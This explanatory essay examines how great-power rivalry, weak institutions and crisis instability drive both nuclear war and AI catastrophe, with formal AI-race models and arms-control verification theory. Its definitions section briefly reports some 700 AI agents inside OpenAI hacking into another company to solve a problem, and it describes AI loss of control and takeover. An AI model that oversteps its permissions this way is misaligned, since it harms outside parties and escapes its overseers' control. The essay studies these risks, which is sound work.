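# Shared Root Causes of Nuclear and AI Catastrophe, and the Correlation Between the Two Risks

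## What it means for two catastrophes to share a cause

Two catastrophes share a cause when changing a single condition would change the probability of both. Researchers who study global catastrophes trace large nuclear war and disasters from advanced artificial intelligence (AI) to some of the same conditions in world politics, even though a nuclear war would begin with missiles and an AI disaster with software that people can no longer control or that someone has used for mass killing. These conditions include great-power rivalry (sustained competition for security and power among the strongest states, here chiefly the United States, China and Russia), weak international institutions, and crisis instability, in which each side in a confrontation gains by acting first or fears that the other does.

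### The two catastrophes

A nuclear catastrophe is a nuclear war that kills at least hundreds of millions of people, whether or not civilisation recovers. This excludes the use of a single warhead on a battlefield. An all-out exchange between the United States and Russia would probably qualify, and so might a smaller war that set enough cities on fire. Smoke that rises into the stratosphere, where rain cannot wash it out, would cool the ground and shorten the growing season, and the resulting famine could reach countries that were not attacked.

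This threshold is well below extinction. In *Nuclear War as a Global Catastrophic Risk*, Scouras (2019) objected to carelessly calling nuclear war an existential risk. In his view, it is clearly a global catastrophic risk and not an existential one, though both its likelihood and its consequences are highly uncertain. The word "existential" has a narrow meaning in this literature. Toby Ord's *The Precipice* (2020) reserves it for the destruction of humanity's long-term potential, whether by extinction, a collapse without recovery or a dystopia without escape.

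An AI catastrophe is a disaster on the same scale or worse that advanced AI causes, through loss of control or deliberate misuse. Loss of control means that AI systems pursue their goals by means nobody intended and people cannot stop them. The Los Angeles Times' *Is there really a 10% chance AI could kill us all?* (2026) describes a small and recoverable case in which some 700 AI agents inside OpenAI hacked into another company in the summer of 2026 to solve a problem. An example of misuse would be a government or a cult that designs a pathogen with an AI system's help and releases it. Ord would count a takeover as existential even if it left most people alive but permanently powerless, while any estimate that uses a death toll leaves such a takeover out.

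Estimates of the two risks also need a rule for classifying events that involve both. Suppose an AI system in a warning centre mistakes a satellite fault for an attack, and a war follows. That war counts only as a nuclear catastrophe, because counting it as both would count the same deaths twice. Published estimates are seldom this strict. *Some thoughts on Toby Ord's existential risk estimates*, a commentary on the table of risks in Ord's book, lists five things that his "unaligned AI" might cover, including AI that works as intended but destabilises nuclear strategy as a by-product. Its author could not tell which of them Ord meant. Forecasters in the Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* (2026) disagreed over much the same point, and part of their dispute is about how to classify catastrophes. Some argued that AI is becoming so involved in every route to catastrophe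 that a catastrophe without it is hard to imagine, while others regarded the non-AI routes as substantial dangers in their own right.

### Risk factors

The idea of a shared cause grows out of what Ord calls an existential risk factor, which is something that raises total existential risk, whether or not it could destroy humanity's potential by itself. In *Toby Ord on the precipice and humanity’s potential futures* (Wiblin, Koehler and Harris, 2020), he explains the concept by imagining a button that guarantees a century without war between great powers. The size of the risk factor is how much pressing the button would lower total existential risk. It can be compared directly with the risk from asteroids or pandemics because they are measured in the same unit. Ord wanted this comparison because he thought his colleagues were too quick to admire work on asteroids, a very small risk, and to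 overlook people trying to ease tensions between China and America.

Risk factors overlap, so their sizes need not add up to the total risk. If rivalry does part of its harm by weakening international institutions, then ending the rivalry also removes part of the harm from weak institutions, and repairing the institutions afterwards lowers risk by less than a separate estimate would suggest. Ord also called the concept of a risk factor dangerous. Nearly everything people value in a society, such as better education, plausibly lowers existential risk a little, and he feared that people would use the concept to justify generic work that is already popular.

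*Risks from Great Power Conflicts* (Tse, 2018) compares great-power conflict to tobacco, a risk factor for many diseases, including lung cancer. Such conflict could likewise lead to many kinds of disaster, including nuclear winter with mass starvation, and a race to build advanced AI in which competitors give up safety research for speed. Tse cited India, which began a nuclear weapons programme after its 1962 war with China, as an example of how war makes states more willing to take technological risks. He also extended the comparison to the causes of conflict. A lower tobacco tax leads to more smoking, and a new technology such as geoengineering (deliberate alteration of the climate) could similarly lead to more conflict.

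Risk factors for nuclear or AI catastrophe can't be measured the way epidemiologists measured the harm of tobacco, by comparing deaths among smokers and non-smokers. There is only one world to observe, and it has had neither catastrophe. Claims about how much a factor such as international tension raises either risk therefore rest on judgement and on arguments about how it could cause a catastrophe.

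### Shared causes, direct links and prevention

Two risks can be connected without having a cause in common, and the remedy depends on the kind of connection.

Rivalry between great powers is one possible shared cause. *Great power conflict*, a guide by the researcher Stephen Clare for the careers advice non-profit 80,000 Hours, reports that during the rivalry between the United States and the Soviet Union, the world's stock of warheads grew from about 300 in 1950 to over 64,000 in 1986, and leaders were more likely to read accidents and false alarms as hostile when tensions were high. Clare expects rivalry between the United States and China to affect AI differently, with each side neglecting safety to develop the technology faster because it fears falling behind. If he is right, calmer relations would lower both risks, even if no AI system were ever involved with nuclear weapons.

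A direct link exists when one risk affects the other. The plainest example is AI in nuclear warning systems. Militaries may feel pressure to put AI into nuclear command and control because it processes data faster, but, as Clare notes, AI systems are known to behave unexpectedly in unfamiliar settings. The Federation of American Scientists (FAS) describes such systems as already entering military decision-making and questions of nuclear stability. A ban on AI in launch decisions would remove this link but would do nothing about a pathogen that someone designs with AI. Real cases can involve both a direct link and a shared cause. Clare also describes a state that attacks because it fears its rival is about to gain a decisive lead in AI. In that case AI makes war more likely, but only because the two states are already rivals.

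In the third structure, one catastrophe prevents the other. A nuclear war that wrecked the chip factories, data centres and power grids of the leading AI countries would stop the development of advanced AI at least temporarily, though it is uncertain for how long. Clare thinks that rebuilding after a war much larger than the Second World War could cost tens of trillions of dollars, with fewer intact economies to pay for it, but he guesses that humanity would eventually restore industrial civilisation. The AI risk might then return decades later, in a poorer world. An AI catastrophe that killed everyone would permanently prevent nuclear war, since nobody would be left to fight one.

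### Three routes from great-power conflict

Clare distinguishes three routes by which great-power conflict could damage humanity's long-term future. In one of them, high tension raises other dangers even without a war. The Soviet Union signed the Biological Weapons Convention in 1972 but kept developing biological weapons for decades in search of a military advantage. Accidental releases from its facilities killed dozens of people and could have started a pandemic. Tension also disrupts cooperation on unrelated issues, as when China left climate talks with the United States in 2022 to protest American conduct over Taiwan.

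War is the most direct route. Most wars stay small, but a few grow enormously. Among the 95 interstate wars since 1816 in the dataset Clare uses, the median war caused 8,000 battle deaths. The mean is 334,000, pulled up by the Second World War, which alone accounts for almost 17 million. There are now about 10,000 nuclear warheads, and a war that escalated to using them could kill as large a share of humanity in hours as Genghis Khan's conquests did in two decades.

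The remaining route is the political order that follows a great war. The winners reshape institutions and spread their values, and an authoritarian victor with modern surveillance tools might entrench its power for a very long time. Clare acknowledges that a war's long-run effect on politics need not be bad, since the Second World War left much of the world more democratic. He bases his case mainly on weapons, deaths and the dangers of a technological race.

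Rivalry between states could lead to nuclear catastrophe almost entirely through war. For AI catastrophe, tension probably matters more than war, since states can race to build dangerous systems for years without fighting. A policy that prevented open war but left the rivalry as bitter as before would therefore greatly reduce the nuclear risk, but perhaps reduce the AI risk only a little.

### Which futures contain which catastrophe

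The two catastrophes are positively correlated if, across all the ways the century could go, weighted by likelihood, they occur in the same future more often than they would by chance, and negatively correlated if they do so less often. A shared cause tends to make the correlation positive because it concentrates both catastrophes in hostile futures and leaves few of either in calm ones. Prevention makes the two less likely to occur in the same future. A direct link, like the one through warning systems, can make them more likely to occur together even if the states concerned have little rivalry.

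A correlation alone does not show which of these structures produced it. In *How likely are various precursors of existential risk*, one forecaster puts the chance of a large war at roughly 60% if artificial superintelligence (AI far beyond human ability) arrives within ten years, and roughly 25% if it does not. The forecaster's stated reason is destabilisation, a direct link from AI to war. From the percentages alone, a reader could just as easily have concluded that rivalry drives both the arrival of superintelligence and war.

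Correlation also determines how seriously to take the possibility that both disasters happen. Ord was sceptical of arguments from "double catastrophes" because two unlikely, unrelated events will almost never coincide, so such arguments depend on some connection between the events.

### How large the risks might be

Ord's 2020 figures are personal judgements about existential catastrophe over the following hundred years. He gave nuclear war 1 in 1,000, unaligned AI 1 in 10, and all sources together 1 in 6. The AI figure combines an even chance that someone creates something more intelligent than humanity this century with a 20% chance that humanity then loses control of its future. The total assumes that people recognise the danger and respond. Ord told Wiblin and colleagues that he would say 1 in 3 if people mostly kept ignoring it. He presented the numbers as right to within a factor of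 about three, which *Some thoughts on Toby Ord's existential risk estimates* calls surprisingly confident even so.

In a guide for 80,000 Hours whose war forecasts date from 2023, Clare guesses that a war has between a 0.05% and a 2% chance of seriously damaging the long-term future this century. This estimate covers only the damage that the war does directly, so it excludes an AI disaster that rivalry made more likely in peacetime. 80,000 Hours puts the direct existential risk from nuclear weapons at around 0.01% over a hundred years, a tenth of Ord's figure.

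More recent estimates come from surveys. *Can Humanity Achieve a Century of Nuclear Peace?* (Williams, Karger and colleagues, 2024) surveyed 110 specialists and 41 "superforecasters", people with a record of accurate predictions, on the chance that nuclear weapons kill at least 10 million people by 2045. The medians in the table come from the Belfer Center's *Risk of large-scale nuclear war*. For AI, the Forecasting Research Institute asked its panel in May and June 2026 about a catastrophe in which more than a tenth of humanity dies within five years. The panel gave separate answers for two scenarios for 2030: slow progress, in which AI is still a capable assistant, and rapid progress, in which it matches or surpasses the best humans at mental and physical tasks.

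| Group | Event | By mid-century | By 2100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nuclear experts, Belfer Center | Nuclear weapons kill at least 10 million | 5% (by 2045) | not asked |
| Superforecasters, Belfer Center | Nuclear weapons kill at least 10 million | 1% (by 2045) | not asked |
| AI experts, slow progress, Forecasting Research Institute | AI catastrophe kills over 10% of humanity | 1% (by 2050) | 2% |
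| AI experts, rapid progress, Forecasting Research Institute | AI catastrophe kills over 10% of humanity | 5% (by 2050) | 10% |

The similar-looking mid-century columns use very different thresholds. The AI threshold, a tenth of humanity, is about 800 million people, some eighty times the nuclear one. The AI question comes close to the definition of an AI catastrophe given above. The nuclear question is much looser than the definition of a nuclear catastrophe, so the probability of a nuclear catastrophe by 2045 must be lower than these respondents' 5% or 1%, by an amount they were not asked to estimate. The Carnegie Endowment's *Forecasting Nuclear Escalation Risks* (2025) recommends measuring disagreement like that between the two groups because it gives some sense of how uncertain the forecasts are.

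AI researchers as a group give higher figures when the question covers more than deaths. The research group AI Impacts surveyed them in December 2024 and published the results in September 2026. The median respondent put the chance that AI causes extinction or a similarly lasting and severe loss of human power at 10%, up from 5% a year earlier, according to Portfolio's *Nem csak a techcégek lázadói félnek* (2026). Only about a tenth of the researchers invited replied. In September 2026, the Los Angeles Times quoted a higher personal estimate from Evan Hubinger, who works on aligning AI with human values at the developer Anthropic. He put the chance of human extinction from AI within a decade at more than 10%.

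### One budget, three uses

A foundation with one budget for lowering these risks could spend it on the shared cause, the rivalry between Washington and Beijing, for example by funding diplomats and crisis channels. It could instead address nuclear risk alone, through safer warning systems and tighter control of launches, or AI risk alone, through research into keeping advanced systems under human control. Easing the rivalry would reduce both risks, but a foundation may find it far harder to influence two governments than to improve one warning system. The value of each choice also depends on what else would happen, because averting a nuclear war achieves less in a future that an AI catastrophe would have ruined anyway.

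## Great-power rivalry

Two states can become bitter rivals even if neither wants anything the other has. No higher authority protects states, so each has to protect itself, and the weapons that make one state safer make its neighbour less safe. John Herz named this the security dilemma in *Idealist Internationalism and the Security Dilemma* (1950).

### The security dilemma

Two states, A and B, may both want only to be left alone and still end up in an arms race. A cannot be sure of B's intentions, so it buys missiles in case B attacks. B sees the missiles but cannot tell why A bought them. It has to plan for a possible attack, so it buys its own missiles and keeps some ready to launch at short notice. A takes this as proof that it was right to worry, and buys more. After a few rounds, both have spent a great deal and are in more danger than when they started.

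Robert Jervis argued in *Cooperation Under the Security Dilemma* (1978) that how severe this spiral becomes depends on whether attack is easier than defence, and on whether offensive weapons look different from defensive ones. A state can protect itself with fortifications without alarming other states, because it can't use them to invade. When attack has the advantage and the weapons look alike, even peaceful states have reason to arm quickly and assume the worst.

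The argument assumes that both states are peaceful. If B plans to conquer A, then A's missiles are a sensible response and restraint would make an attack more likely. Governments rarely know at the time which situation they are in.

### The missile gap

In October 1957 the Soviet Union launched Sputnik, the first satellite, on a rocket designed to carry nuclear warheads between continents. American intelligence analysts soon estimated that the Soviets might have about 500 intercontinental missiles within about four years. The Soviet leader, Nikita Khrushchev, encouraged American fears by boasting about his missile factories, and John F. Kennedy ran for president in 1960 on a promise to close the "missile gap".

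The missile gap was in America's favour. After satellites had photographed the likely sites, the National Intelligence Estimate of September 1961 put the Soviet force at between 10 and 25 launchers, and the true number was probably four.

By then Kennedy had already responded by raising the share of bombers on fifteen-minute alert from a third to a half, and the United States went on to deploy 1,000 Minuteman missiles. Soviet leaders now faced a real missile gap, which Khrushchev tried to close cheaply in 1962 by placing shorter-range missiles in Cuba. After the resulting crisis, the Soviet Union built more than a thousand intercontinental missiles of its own. Forces that could respond quickly were also easier to use by mistake. The journalist Eric Schlosser describes how President Eisenhower secretly allowed American commanders in Europe to use nuclear weapons against a Soviet invasion,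 although he knew that someone down the chain of command might do something foolish.

Fear explains only part of this build-up. Kennedy settled on the large Minuteman force after the satellite evidence had come in. He had made promises to voters, and the Air Force wanted many more missiles than it got. People who benefit from a rivalry can keep it going after the original fear has proved unfounded.

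### The same dilemma with AI

AI fits Jervis's description of a severe security dilemma fairly well. A data centre that trains a model to find flaws in a country's own software can also train one to exploit flaws in a rival's, and the two projects look the same from outside. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung, 2026) points out that nobody can count AI like planes or missiles, and that assessments of what a system can do are imprecise and often wrong. Satellites settled the question of the missile gap within four years of Sputnik, but a photograph of a data centre would not show how capable its models are.

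Analysts disagree about whether AI favours attack. Some fear that it could find a rival's submarines and mobile missile launchers, while the political scientist James Fearon thinks that countermeasures would defeat such a system and that even a superintelligence would struggle to overcome them. But the belief that AI favours attack can drive a spiral of escalation even if it is wrong. If leaders think that the first state to build superintelligence could dominate all the others, a rival's commercial progress starts to look like preparation for conquest.

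The comparison with missiles has limits. Hatz (2025), in *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research*, reviewed 43 works that draw lessons from nuclear history and found that scholars tend not to call AI competition as a whole an arms race, because AI is a general-purpose technology with uses across the economy. Its military applications could still produce one. A state that slows its AI industry may lose medicines and economic growth as well as weapons, so it gives up more than a state that forgoes a missile. These civilian benefits also mean that much of what looks like racing would happen between friendly countries.

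### A model of the race

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) models a race between *n* teams to build the first powerful AI. Each team has a capability *c*, which is a random number between 0 and a ceiling *µ*. Its only choice is its level of safety *s*, between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (total safety). Precautions slow a team down, so its score is *c* − *s*, and the team with the highest score builds its AI first. That AI works with probability *s* and causes a disaster with probability 1 − *s*.

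Each team values its own success at 1, a disaster at 0, and a rival's success at 1 − *e*, where *e* is the enmity between teams. A team does not care who wins if *e* is 0, and considers a rival's success as bad as a disaster if *e* is 1.

Suppose that no team knows anyone's capability, not even its own. All the teams then choose the same *s*, and each wins with probability 1/*n*. A team that cuts its safety by a tiny amount *ε* raises its chance of winning by *ε*/*µ*. Winning instead of letting a rival win is worth *s* × *e*, so the expected gain is *εse*/*µ*. The cost is an extra risk of *ε* in the cases where the team would have won anyway, which comes to *ε*/*n*. Teams keep cutting until the gain equals the cost:

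*s* = *µ*/(*en*)

The probability of disaster is therefore 1 − *µ*/(*en*), or zero if *µ* is at least *en*. It rises with the number of teams and the enmity between them. It falls as *µ* grows, because when the ceiling is high, skill decides the race and a team gains little by skimping on safety.

The result changes if every team knows every other team's capability. The most capable team then always wins, and its safety level, *s*, depends on its lead over the second team, *Δ*. To overtake the leader, the second team would have to lower its own safety below *s* − *Δ*. That is worth doing only if *s* − *Δ* is greater than *s*(1 − *e*), the value to the second team of letting the leader win. The leader can therefore choose a safety level of *Δ*/*e*, up to a maximum of 1, without being overtaken. In a close race, *Δ* is almost zero, so the leader takes almost no precautions.

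Setting *µ* to 1 in the paper's formulas gives the following probabilities of disaster. They show how the model behaves and are not forecasts.

| Teams | Enmity | No team knows any capability | Each team knows only its own | Every team knows all capabilities |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.5 | 0% | 56% | 42% |
| 2 | 1 | 50% | 67% | 67% |
| 5 | 0.5 | 60% | 72% | 67% |
| 5 | 1 | 80% | 83% | 83% |

In every row, the danger is lowest when teams know nothing about anyone's capability, including their own. Armstrong and colleagues found that knowing only one's own capability can be more or less dangerous than knowing every team's, depending on the enmity between teams and on how much capability matters (*µ*). More teams usually mean more danger, but when each team knows only its own capability and *µ* is high, adding teams can reduce the danger, because only weak teams take risks and a weak team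 is less likely to win against a larger field.

In *Uncertainty, Information, and Risk in International Technology Races*, Emery-Xu, Park and Trager (2023) model how knowledge of rivals affects risk. In their model, states compete less when they discover they are far apart in the race, but cut safety drastically when they discover they are close. They also found that public information is usually less risky than private information, and that a race is usually more dangerous when a small lead greatly raises the chance of victory.

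Great-power rivalry enters the Armstrong model mainly through *e*, the enmity between teams. When teams have no information, lowering enmity from 1 to 0.5 removes the danger if there are two teams, but only reduces it from 80% to 60% if there are five.

### States that fall behind

The teams in that model choose once, whereas *Safety Not Guaranteed* (Stafford, Trager and Dafoe, 2022) models two states that learn about a risky technology over time. Each state decides whether to deploy now or wait until it knows how to make the technology safer. A disaster would harm both states.

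In this model, the shared risk can fall when the state that is behind catches up. If enmity is high and the gap is small, that state cuts corners while it is behind, because a gamble is its best chance of winning. If enmity is moderate, or the state is not very capable, it uses the risky technology only if it catches up. By this reasoning, an American lead over China would be reassuring only if China were too far behind to gamble or did not much mind losing.

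Safety research can also reduce risk less than expected. When states are holding back from the most dangerous version of a technology, making that version a little safer may persuade them to use it, which cancels some or all of the benefit. Safety research can still help in the model, but how much depends on how states respond.

These models assume that people respond to a rival's recklessness with recklessness. Fernández Domingos and Han (2026) tested this in *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment*, with 338 people racing in pairs. Each round, players could move one step safely or one and a half steps unsafely. Unsafe moves gave a larger immediate reward but raised the chance of a setback for a player who won or tied, up to 10%, 60% or 90% depending on the version of the game. The game lasted at least five rounds, after which each extra round had a 20%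 chance of being the last.

The data supported neither of the two predictions the researchers had registered in advance. People did not play significantly more safely when the maximum risk was 90% than when it was 60%, and their general attitude to risk did not predict their choices. In an exploratory search for other patterns, the researchers found that players were more likely to choose the unsafe move after their opponent had done so, and this held in every version of the analysis. They found weaker evidence that falling behind made players choose less safely, which was statistically significant in only one of the two full analyses. Both patterns need to be confirmed in a new experiment. The setback also hurt only the player who had taken the risk, so the experiment does not show how people behave when one player's mistake could ruin both.

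### The case against racing

Rendall and colleagues argue that a race to superintelligence would expose the United States to three dangers. The United States might lose the race. The race might provoke a war, possibly nuclear, by encouraging states to automate nuclear decisions and making them fear a sudden shift in the balance of power. People might also lose control of the technology, in which case it would hardly matter which country had been ahead.

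Like Tse and Clare, they expect competitors in an AI race to neglect safety for speed, which makes a loss of control more likely. A race also shortens the time for aligning AI with human intentions, hinders public debate by encouraging secrecy, and makes it harder for American and Chinese scientists to work together on safety. The least cautious developer may also decide the outcome for everyone. They cite a 2020 survey that found 72 projects in 37 countries aiming at artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can do most mental work as well as the best people. Several of these projects belonged to developers who dismissed safety concerns.

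They also quote Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang, who warn that the mood of a future AI race could resemble the Cold War attitude of "Better dead than Red". Officials who think that way might accept a double-digit chance of losing control of AI if the alternative were falling behind. In the Armstrong model, this attitude corresponds to an enmity close to 1.

Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum (2025), two of the three authors, had made the argument about national self-interest a year earlier in *Against racing to AGI*. They started with the payoffs that a supporter of racing might assume, then lowered two of them. They reduced the payoff from 2 to 1 if both states race, because of the added risk of catastrophe, and from 4 to 3 if only one does, because they doubted that AGI would let one country dominate the rest. A rival only slightly behind might still be able to defend itself, and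 spies might steal the leading model.

| A state's choice | Payoff if the rival holds back | Payoff if the rival races |
|---|---|---|
| Supporters of racing: hold back | 3 | 0 |
| Supporters of racing: race | 4 | 2 |
| Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum: hold back | 3 | 0 |
| Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum: race | 3 | 1 |

With the supporters' numbers, racing is better whatever the rival does. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum conclude that this is not true with their own numbers, but racing is still better if the rival races and equally good if the rival holds back. A government unsure about its rival would therefore still race, so their conclusion helps their argument less than it seems to.

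Their better argument is that a state's choice affects its rival's choice. A government that races convinces its rival that it has to race too, and both end up with 1 instead of 3. They also mention that human extinction might be much worse than a rival's victory, but they leave this out of the table. If so, the payoff when both race would fall below 0, and a state would do better to hold back even if its rival raced.

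The disagreement therefore depends heavily on how bad losing would be. *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (2026) models this with two countries that choose between a race and a moratorium. A country gets 1 if it wins safely and 1 − *W* if it loses safely, where *W* is the size of the winner's advantage. *W* corresponds to enmity in the Armstrong model. If *W* is small, a country gives up little by losing, and a moratorium can be in its own interest. A government that expects the winner to rule the world will put *W* near 1.

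### What leaders and developers said in 2026

In September 2026 Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, called for "pacing the frontier". *Cooperating against Catastrophe* (2026) explains this as slowing the development of AI capabilities so that safety research and institutions can catch up. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum report that Amodei and Sam Altman, the chief executive of OpenAI, had earlier said that a more democratic world depends on democracies developing AGI before authoritarian states such as China. Amodei's two positions are compatible as long as the United States would still be ahead after slowing down.

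President Trump took a different view that same month. Rendall and colleagues quote him as saying "WHOEVER WINS AI, WINS!" and insisting that the United States was leading China and everyone else. The *New York Times* report they cite had a headline about his claim that reining in AI would take only a smart president. In August, Meta's chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, had written of the importance of "actions that accelerate American innovation and slow geopolitical rivals".

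Rendall and colleagues see no public sign, in China's words or actions, that it is trying to beat the United States to superintelligence. They quote Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, who studies the rhetoric of the AI race and concludes that people and organisations associated with the United States created and promoted the story of a race almost entirely by themselves.

### Is China racing?

Public statements are weak evidence about a secret programme, so it helps to look at conduct. In 2025, Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum noted that governments were investing relatively little in the most advanced AI systems, researchers still moved between countries, and anyone could download many leading models. They thought all of this would be quite unlikely in a real race. Rendall and colleagues add that neither the United States nor China has imposed the secrecy of the nuclear arms race, and that Washington has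 repeatedly loosened its limits on selling advanced chips to China.

Rendall and colleagues also cite contrary evidence, an October 2025 NBC News report that China was starting to talk about superintelligence. Two states can also become rivals in AI without either aiming at superintelligence, if each wants the better military and the stronger economy.

An imaginary race could still be dangerous, just as the imaginary missile gap became dangerous after the United States responded to it. Rendall and colleagues think China might likewise feel forced to race if people in Washington come to believe that a race is under way. They also think the American technology industry, which does much of the lobbying, resembles earlier interest groups that exaggerated foreign threats for their own benefit.

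There is no good public evidence that China is already racing to superintelligence, but it is much more plausible that rivalry could start such a race.

### Would companies race anyway?

The teams in the Armstrong model need not be countries. Companies compete for customers, investors and researchers, and would do so even if all governments were on good terms. *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025) treats the race as a contest between the United States and China, but acknowledges that this is a simplification and that private firms and smaller states may also be players.

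Research suggests that commercial competition can be dangerous by itself. *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (2026) describes a finding by Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues that splitting the industry among more developers shifts a fixed pool of resources towards speed.

Competing firms can restrain themselves too. In *Cooperating against Catastrophe*, two firms choose how fast to develop AI while safety knowledge advances at a steady rate. A disaster would permanently end both firms' profits. Both pause when they are level and only slightly beyond what is safe, but race when they are far beyond it. The model includes no governments, so the racing comes entirely from competition for profit under a shared danger.

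Rivalry between states adds an obstacle to regulation. A government can require every company in its territory to take the same precautions, so that none of them loses by being careful, but it can't require this of companies abroad. Friendly governments may agree on common rules, but when two states are enemies, each has a reason not to regulate its own industry. Rendall and colleagues report that critics of AI regulation, including the Trump administration, already cite the risk of losing ground to competitors. According to Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum, OpenAI used the race with China to argue against regulations such as those on copyrighted material.

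It is hard to tell how much regulation the rivalry has prevented, because companies that oppose a rule would probably cite jobs or innovation instead without the rivalry. Better relations between the two countries would remove one strong argument against regulation, but would not ensure that either government would regulate.

### Does a lead buy time for safety?

The most serious defence of racing to develop AI accepts that the technology is dangerous. In June 2024 the researcher Leopold Aschenbrenner argued that the United States should stay well ahead so that it could "cash in" part of its lead when necessary and use the time to work on safety. If rivals were close behind, in his view, stopping would risk letting them overtake it.

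The Armstrong model partly supports him. When every team knows the others' capabilities, the leader's safety is *Δ*/*e*, so a leader with a larger lead takes more precautions. But the lead in that model comes from greater skill. A country that gets ahead by neglecting safety has already given up some of the safety that the lead was supposed to provide.

Rendall and colleagues object that the plan also assumes that China would not attack before the United States reached superintelligence, and that the US government would care enough about safety to use its lead to slow down. They see little sign of such concern in the Trump administration. An American monopoly could also help a dictator take power at home.

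The lead also would not provide much extra time if China could steal it. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum cite a five-level scale of computer security on which AI companies generally reach level two or three, and only level five would stop a determined attack by a powerful state.

They also argue that if racing doubles the pace of development, each generation of AI is at the frontier for half as long, so safety researchers have half as long to learn from it before a more powerful one replaces it. Supporters of racing reply that safety researchers need powerful systems to study and may need those systems' help with the research. That is a good reason to keep building them, but a weak reason to build them as fast as possible. A lead can help with safety if whoever holds it intends to slow down and can protect it from theft. A policy of simply going faster than China meets neither condition.

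### How far rivalry drives each risk

Great-power rivalry is close to a necessary condition for most nuclear catastrophes. Great powers build large arsenals and keep weapons ready to launch because they fear one another. Even an accidental war requires missiles already aimed at an enemy. The main exception is a war between smaller nuclear powers such as India and Pakistan, which have their own reasons to fight. But rivalry is far from sufficient, since the United States and the Soviet Union were enemies for more than forty years without a nuclear war. Better relations also reduce the danger only slowly. Arsenals shrank a great deal after the Cold War, but thousands of warheads remained.

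Great-power rivalry probably affects AI risk less than nuclear risk, and its effect on AI risk is harder to measure. Rivalry makes losing the AI race worse, gives governments a reason not to regulate, and makes it harder for scientists in different countries to share what they know about safety. The evidence for these effects consists mostly of models, arguments and political statements. Even if the great powers were on good terms, a company could still lose control of its AI, or a cult could misuse it.

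No country benefits if a rival loses control of a superintelligence, so rivals also have a common interest in AI that they lack in most military competition. For much the same reason, the United States gave the Soviet Union information about permissive action links, devices that prevent the unauthorised use of nuclear weapons. Rendall and colleagues think that countries could likewise share methods for aligning AI, even without a wider agreement.

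The main rivalry also differs somewhat between the two risks. The AI competition is chiefly between the United States and China, while the United States and Russia own most of the world's nuclear warheads. Better relations between the United States and China would make a war over Taiwan less likely and remove much of the pressure to race in AI, but they would do little about the missiles that the United States and Russia aim at each other.

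## Weak international institutions

Rival states can sometimes restrain one another, as the United States and the Soviet Union did when they signed arms treaties while aiming thousands of warheads at each other. They do so through international institutions, meaning the rules that states agree on and the bodies that check compliance. If weak institutions are a shared cause of nuclear and AI risk, separate from rivalry, stronger ones would lower both risks even if the rivalry continued.

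### What an institution has to do

An institution can restrain two rivals only if both accept a limit, each can detect the other's violations, and a violator ends up worse off than if it had complied. Within a country, a parliament sets limits and the police and courts enforce them, but no such authority exists above states.

A state has to consent to any limit on itself, unlike a parliamentary minority, which can be outvoted. Rival states rarely want the same limit. *Trump, Xi, Putin Hold First Nuclear Summit Amid Global Tensions*, an article from the American advocacy group AMAC, cites a Stockholm International Peace Research Institute estimate that in January 2026 Russia had about 5,420 nuclear warheads, the United States 5,042 and China 620. A freeze at those numbers would leave China permanently behind, while an equal ceiling at the American level would let it expand its arsenal about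 eightfold. China says the other two should make substantial cuts first, according to Kang's *Trump, Xi, Putin Wrap Up Historic Summit*.

States can sign the same treaty for different reasons. *The Purposes of Arms Control* (2018) argues that successful agreements have served several purposes at once, including disarmament, stability and advantage over the other side. Its main example is the Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty of 1972, which limited missile defences.

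Treaty violations are hard to punish. The United Nations Security Council can impose sanctions, but the United States, Russia, China, Britain and France can each veto them, so the Council can't punish the states that matter most to nuclear and AI risk. A state can also leave a treaty. North Korea announced its withdrawal from the Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT) in 2003 and tested a nuclear bomb three years later. When one great power breaks an agreement, the usual penalty is that the other side stops complying too. This can work without a world authority if the other side discovers the breach early enough to respond.

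### Why proof of compliance can be dangerous

*Why Arms Control Is So Rare* (Coe and Vaynman, 2019) argues that states refuse weapons inspections because inspectors see too much. Someone who checks that a military base contains no banned missiles also learns how to attack the base. Most explanations of arms races say that states fear secret cheating, but the paper argues that this can't be the whole explanation, because a state could prove its honesty by letting inspectors in.

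In their model, one state can arm and the other tries to detect it. In each period, the first state can spend *k* on a secret weapons programme, which succeeds with probability *λ*. Success becomes public at once. If the programme has not yet succeeded, the other state detects it with probability *τ*, so the chance that the cheating comes to light is *λ* + *τ*(1 − *λ*). The cheat then loses its reward for complying, which can be at most *S*, the total that the two states save by having a deal. Leaving out the model's discount on later payoffs, the first state will comply if

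[*λ* + *τ*(1 − *λ*)] × *S* ≥ *λG* − *k*

where *G* is how much better off it would be with the weapons than under punishment.

Suppose, for illustration, that *S* is 5, *G* is 40 and *k* is 1. If the programme has a 10% chance of success in each period, cheating is worth 3. The chance of exposure then has to be at least 60%, which requires inspectors to detect an unfinished programme at least 56% of the time. If the chance of success is only 5%, cheating is worth 1, and a detection rate of 16% is enough. Weapons that a state can build quickly therefore need much closer monitoring.

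Monitoring also has an upper limit. As inspectors gain access, they learn more that would help their own government in a war or an arms race, and at some point that government would gain more by using the information than by keeping the deal. Suppose this happens once inspectors have enough access to detect 40% of cheating. A deal on the slower programme is then possible at any detection rate between 16% and 40%, but no deal is possible on the faster one, because the access needed to reassure one state would endanger the other.

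Coe and Vaynman's model predicts that states would always reach a deal if inspections revealed nothing except compliance, however tempting it was to cheat. But Trachtenberg (2025) argues in *Why Arms Control Must Fail* that China and Russia want to overturn the existing order, and that this makes meaningful agreements impossible. Perry World House's *Obstacles to Renewed Arms Control Negotiations* makes the milder point that both sides have to be open to a deal before verification matters. Coe and Vaynman reply that even a government that wants superiority should prefer to get it with little sacrifice. But their model assumes that both sides know how a war or an arms race would turn out for each of them. Real governments often disagree about that, and the weaker side may then reject a deal that gives up what it still hopes to win.

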